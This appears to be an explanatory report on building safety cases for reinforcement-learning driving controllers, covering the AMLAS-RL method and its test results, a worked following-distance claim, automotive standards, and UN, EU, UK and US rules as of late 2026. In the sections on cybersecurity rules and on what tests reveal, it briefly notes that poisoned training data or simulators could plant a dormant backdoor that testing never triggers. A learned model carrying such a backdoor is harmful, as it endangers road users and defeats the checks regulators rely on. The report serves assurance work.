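AMLAS is a method for building safety cases for machine learning. It suits supervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. The paper demonstrates AMLAS-RL on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, running out of energy or spending long in any marked unsafe zone.

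| Stage | What the developer produces | In the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions |
| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in a form engineers can train and test against | No change, because the policy controls the whole vehicle |
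| 3. Data management | A training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan | 500 training runs and 1,000 internal tests with random layouts, plus separate verification tests |
| 4. Model learning | The policy, a development log and internal test results | A DDPG policy that turns 48 sensor readings into two wheel speeds |
| 5. Model verification | Results from an independent team | Random tests, tests that start near the obstacle, and a probability model |
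| 6. Deployment | Integration tests and a log of erroneous behaviour | Described but not carried out |

Stage 3 differs most from the original method. In supervised learning, developers check whether a dataset is relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. A reinforcement-learning policy creates its own data by driving, so Imrie and colleagues apply the same checks to the simulator and the training plan. The simulated physics must match the real vehicle, and the training runs must cover the conditions it will operate in. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers can't see it during development, so they can't tune the policy to its tests.

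| Measure | Requirement | Internal tests | Random verification tests | Tests starting near the obstacle | Probability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal (%) | at least 60 | 60.2 | 60.8 | 57.6 | 60.4 |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle (%) | at most 10 | 7.56 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 5.8 |

The policy appeared to meet all three requirements until the verification team started it 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, where it failed two of them. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend going back to stage 3.

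The results are weaker evidence than they look. With 1,000 tests, the 95 per cent margin of error on the internal success rate is about three percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 58 per cent. With 250 tests near the obstacle, the margin is six points, so the true rate there may reach 60 per cent even though the measured rate did not. The requirement on unsafe zones limits the time in each mission, but the team measured the average over all missions, and an average of 16 steps can include many missions of more than 20.

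The probability model adds little independent evidence. The plan was to estimate its probabilities from 5,000 runs in the same simulator, so any error in the simulator would carry over into those estimates.

The paper's formulas also contain mistakes. As printed, the reward subtracts a penalty of −10 for a collision, which would add 10 to the policy's reward for crashing. The formulas for the probability model swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. In training, successes rose much faster than collisions, so the software probably has the right signs. In a real safety case, a reviewer would have to resolve the difference between the formulas and the software, because the written reward is supposed to show what the developer trained the policy to do.

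In stage 6, engineers would test the policy as part of the complete delivery system. The log has to record sequences of states, because the command that caused a crash may have come several steps earlier. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a policy that learns to drive everywhere in reverse. Such a policy might pass every navigation test but still damage the goods being delivered.

### One claim about a learned cruise controller

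Suppose a learned policy controls a car's acceleration on dry motorways at up to 30 m/s. Its developer claims that the policy keeps a safe following distance within its operational design domain. The hazard is a collision when the car ahead brakes hard. For driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the system to avoid hitting a leading vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has cut in.

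The safe-distance formula used in filters turns this into a number. Suppose the developer assumes a delay of 0.5 seconds, braking of at least 6 m/s² for its own car and at most 8 m/s² for the car ahead. If both cars travel at 30 m/s and the following car holds its speed during the delay, the required gap is

$$30 \times 0.5 + \frac{30^2}{2\times 6} - \frac{30^2}{2\times 8} \approx 34\ \text{metres}.$$

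The claim then breaks down into smaller ones, each with its own evidence.

| Part of the claim | Evidence it needs | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A gap of 34 metres is enough | Braking tests with a full load and worn brakes, and data on how hard other cars brake | Neither car's braking falls outside the assumed limits |
| The car measures gaps and speeds correctly | Comparison with reference instruments, including in low sun and with dirty sensors | Errors on the road stay within the tested margin |
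| The policy keeps the gap in ordinary traffic | Closed-loop tests with reactive traffic and extra hard-braking events | Simulated drivers brake like real ones |
| The filter corrects the policy when needed | A proof of the braking rule and timing tests on the car's computer | The filter does not share the policy's sensor errors |
| The brakes carry out the command | Measurements of delay and tests with failed parts | The total delay stays below 0.5 seconds |
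| The car recognises the limits of its domain | Tests in which rain begins during the drive | The car detects a wet road before it has to brake hard |
| The claim remains true after an update | Repeated tests and provenance records for the new policy | The tests cover the situations that retraining changed |

The assumption about braking is the most likely to fail, because it concerns two cars and the developer controls only one of them. Even that car's braking changes as the tyres wear and the owner loads the boot. If it can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs a gap of 49 metres. With a gap of 34 metres, it would hit the other car, which would have stopped by then, at about 12 m/s.

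Ordinary driving won't reveal this fault in time, because gentle braking shows how the brakes respond but not how much grip remains in an emergency. The developer could collect data from hard stops across the fleet, inspect brakes more often, or assume braking of 5 m/s² from the start and keep the larger gap.

The claim is also false as worded, because the gap becomes too short the moment another car cuts in. A better version would be that the car restores the gap within a stated time and avoids a collision wherever the law requires it to. The Commission's regulation sets that limit by the time to collision when the other vehicle enters the lane. The car must avoid a collision if this time exceeds

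$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed, $\beta$ is the braking deceleration, $\rho$ is the time needed to start braking and $\tau$ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a car whose passengers wear seat belts, the values are 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds.

In the earlier cut-in example, a car was travelling at 25 m/s with another car eight metres ahead at 20 m/s. The time to collision was 1.6 seconds, above the legal limit of 0.67 seconds, so the regulation requires the car to avoid a collision if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. But no action passed the safe-distance filter, because the filter allows for the other car braking fully, while the legal limit is based on it keeping its speed. A safety case that relies on such a filter therefore needs separate evidence about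 what the car does when no action passes.

The regulation applies these cut-in limits in all weather. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, a car can brake at only 4.9 m/s², so the developer would have to exclude such roads from the operating domain or, as the regulation permits, justify different values.

### What the standards require

GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a reading list for UN experts on AI in vehicles. The list includes the four standards that developers most often cite for this kind of safety case.

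ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, including its software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. The rating determines how strict the development process must be. This works well for a brake controller that might lose power, but badly for a learned policy. If a policy brakes at 2 m/s² when it should brake at 4, there may be no fault in the standard's sense, because the computer did exactly what the trained weights specified.

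Code coverage, the share of a program's lines and branches that tests have run, is a usual measure for conventional software, but it also gives little information about a neural network. A typical network performs the same arithmetic for almost any input, so a single drive can run nearly all of its code and show very little about how it would behave elsewhere.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a working camera can't detect a pedestrian against low sun. Developers look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, improve the system, and estimate the remaining risk from conditions they haven't found. Most errors of a learned policy fall under this standard. But a steering error of half a degree may have no distinct trigger, and it becomes dangerous only as the car keeps moving. The developer therefore has to describe whole driving sequences and test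 them again after retraining.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both approaches to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, training data, testing, the safety argument and monitoring after release. Its guidance on data is harder to apply to data that a policy generates by driving than to a dataset that someone can collect and inspect. AMLAS-RL's third stage offers one way to address this difficulty.

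UL 4600 requires a complete safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. It lists many subjects the case has to address and requires developers to keep checking their assumptions after release. It suits learned controllers better than ISO 26262 does because it leaves the choice of method to the developer. For the same reason, it sets no acceptable crash rate and no limit on steering errors. A developer could address every subject on the list with weak evidence, so the standard relies heavily on the assessor's judgment.

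### Whether cybersecurity and update rules cover training

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks during development, production and use, including risks from suppliers. UN Regulation 156 requires them to control software updates by identifying each version, checking whether it affects approved functions and delivering it securely. The European Commission's rules for driverless vehicles require compliance with both.

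A deployed policy's weights are part of the car's software, so Regulations 155 and 156 both apply to them. Training data and simulators are less clearly covered. A carmaker's general duties under Regulation 155 could extend to them, depending on whether the carmaker's risk assessment treats a poisoned dataset or simulator as a threat. Regulation 156 covers released updates but not the training that produced them.

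*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amends the EU rules to require manufacturers to have arrangements with every organisation involved in developing the driving system, including suppliers and service providers, so that the manufacturers' safety management covers this work. This would seem to include labelling companies and simulator suppliers. But the arrangement may be a contract or a quality-management system, and neither would necessarily expose a dormant backdoor.

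Retraining also makes it hard to decide when an update needs a new approval. Earlier UN draft guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommended that AI updates not significantly change certified functions unless certification resumes. A developer could test for such a change by running the old and new policies through the same closed-loop scenes and reporting the largest differences in lane position and following distance.

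### The law in December 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, which do all the driving while they are active. UN Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is also open to countries that regulate vehicles differently.

According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules require audited safety management, credible virtual tests, monitoring on the road and stored safety data. They also require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but the United Nations' formal notice for Regulation 185 (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will enter into force around 30 January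 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

| Rule | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems | Not in force, objection period still open |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Automated driving systems | Adopted, but countries have to put it into national law |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Driverless vehicles in set areas or on set routes, and automated parking | In force |
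| EU Regulation 2026/481 | Added requirements for automated parking, at up to 30 km/h | In force |
| EU Regulation 2026/1188 | Large-scale approval of driver assistance and automated parking | In force |

The EU limits each type of driverless vehicle approved under its small-series scheme to 1,500 registrations a year. In 2026 it began to lift that limit, first for automated parking. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) also adds driver-assistance systems to the approval process for vehicles built in unlimited numbers, using UN Regulation 171. The technical requirements apply only to vehicles fitted with such a system. The learned cruise controller would come under these rules if a driver supervised it, and under the 2022 regulation if it were used in a driverless shuttle.

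Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created a system for authorising self-driving vehicles, which must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. As of 2025, the government planned to finish implementing the Act in the second half of 2027.

The United States has no general process for approving vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and a vehicle that doesn't meet them needs an exemption. According to InsideEVs' *Here's How Zoox's Robotaxi Safety Testing Will Work*, the federal road-safety agency gave Zoox a waiver to charge for rides in robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals. State permission is separate, and only Nevada had given it to Zoox at the time.

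GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that in January the US representative told the UN working party that her country intended to publish the draft global rules for public comment. This commits the US to a consultation but not to a binding rule. At the same meeting, China's representative described a national regulation that follows the global draft but adds more detailed provisions. It is unclear from her description whether that regulation is in force.

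### What an outsider can check

Much of the evidence behind an approval is confidential. Under the EU's 2022 regulation, the manufacturer may keep some of its hazard analysis on its own premises, where the authority can inspect it. Outsiders know that an authority accepted the safety argument but can't test it.

Companies also publish their own frameworks. In the introduction to its safety report, NVIDIA explains that end-to-end systems turn sensor input into trajectories, and recommends adding guardrails and measures of uncertainty. It also describes an inspection laboratory for its partners' systems, which a national accreditation body has accredited for inspections against ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and several UN regulations, including No. 155. An outsider can check the accreditation, but it covers the laboratory's competence to inspect and isn't evidence that any particular driving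 model is safe.

Zoox's 2026 framework covers hardware, software and operations, and is meant to trace failures to their causes. InsideEVs praised the company's openness but could not say whether Zoox would publish the results. Without the results, outsiders can assess the plan itself but can't tell whether the cars passed.

The AMLAS-RL demonstration is far smaller than either company's programme, but it is easier to check. It includes the reward, the pass marks, the number of tests and the failed results, so a reader can find the mistakes in its formulas. A company could publish similar information about a cruise controller without releasing its weights. Useful figures would include the assumed braking limits, the number of failures in each group of tests and how often the filter overrode the policy.

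Outsiders can also compare crash records for whole fleets, such as Waymo's. These records are more useful if investigators can link each event to a software version, which the EU regulation requires the car to record. The regulation requires records of events such as collisions and lane changes, but not of the policy's proposed commands or the filter's corrections. The timestamps may be off by a second, in which time DriveZero's teacher makes five decisions.

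### Should learned controllers have their own rules?

The UN rules are meant to be technology-neutral, so they set the same safety goal for learned and hand-written controllers. Siddartha Khastgir, in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), argues that uniform requirements will prevent the fragmented approaches that have caused confusion and extra work. A shared goal is also arguably fairer to pedestrians, since being hit by a car is just as harmful whichever kind of controller it uses. Detailed rules could also go out of date quickly, because a limit written for networks that command the pedals might make no sense for one that plans a path.

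The UN approach gives developers considerable freedom in how they demonstrate safety. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft global rules rely on a safety case instead of a single performance measure. Draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers explain how they compare their system with a competent and careful driver, without presuming that any one method is better.

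This freedom makes the assessor's job harder. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* summarises a proposal for a UN working group on the subject. According to the proposal, approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how developers build systems with machine learning. An authority could receive a long, well-organised safety case and still not know whether 100 million training samples were enough, or whether a small change to the reward matters.

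The disagreement is partly about what tests of the finished car can reveal. They can show that it brakes late or weaves, whatever software it uses. But they are unlikely to expose a backdoor whose trigger never appears during testing, or a reward that favors risking a rare collision to save a few seconds. To find those faults, the assessor needs evidence about training, and general rules may not make clear what to request.

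Requiring specific evidence would address this without dictating the design. The EU regulation already requires manufacturers to list every output the system controls, give its range, and explain whether the control is direct or goes through another vehicle system. This requirement would be more useful for continuous control if it also covered how fast each output can change, because a steering range of 30 degrees either way doesn't limit how suddenly the steering can move within it. Regulators could also require manufacturers to document the trade-offs implied by the reward and the sources of the simulator and weights, and to provide a closed-loop comparison after each retraining.

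The UN working group on AI has begun to identify the risks. Its April draft, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), covers specification, training, data, testing and use on the road, and notes that current rules may need review for AI-specific testing and updates. The group has since limited its examples to driving functions and, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), asked for another year so that it can submit a formal document in June 2027. The document will be a non-binding reference for regulators.
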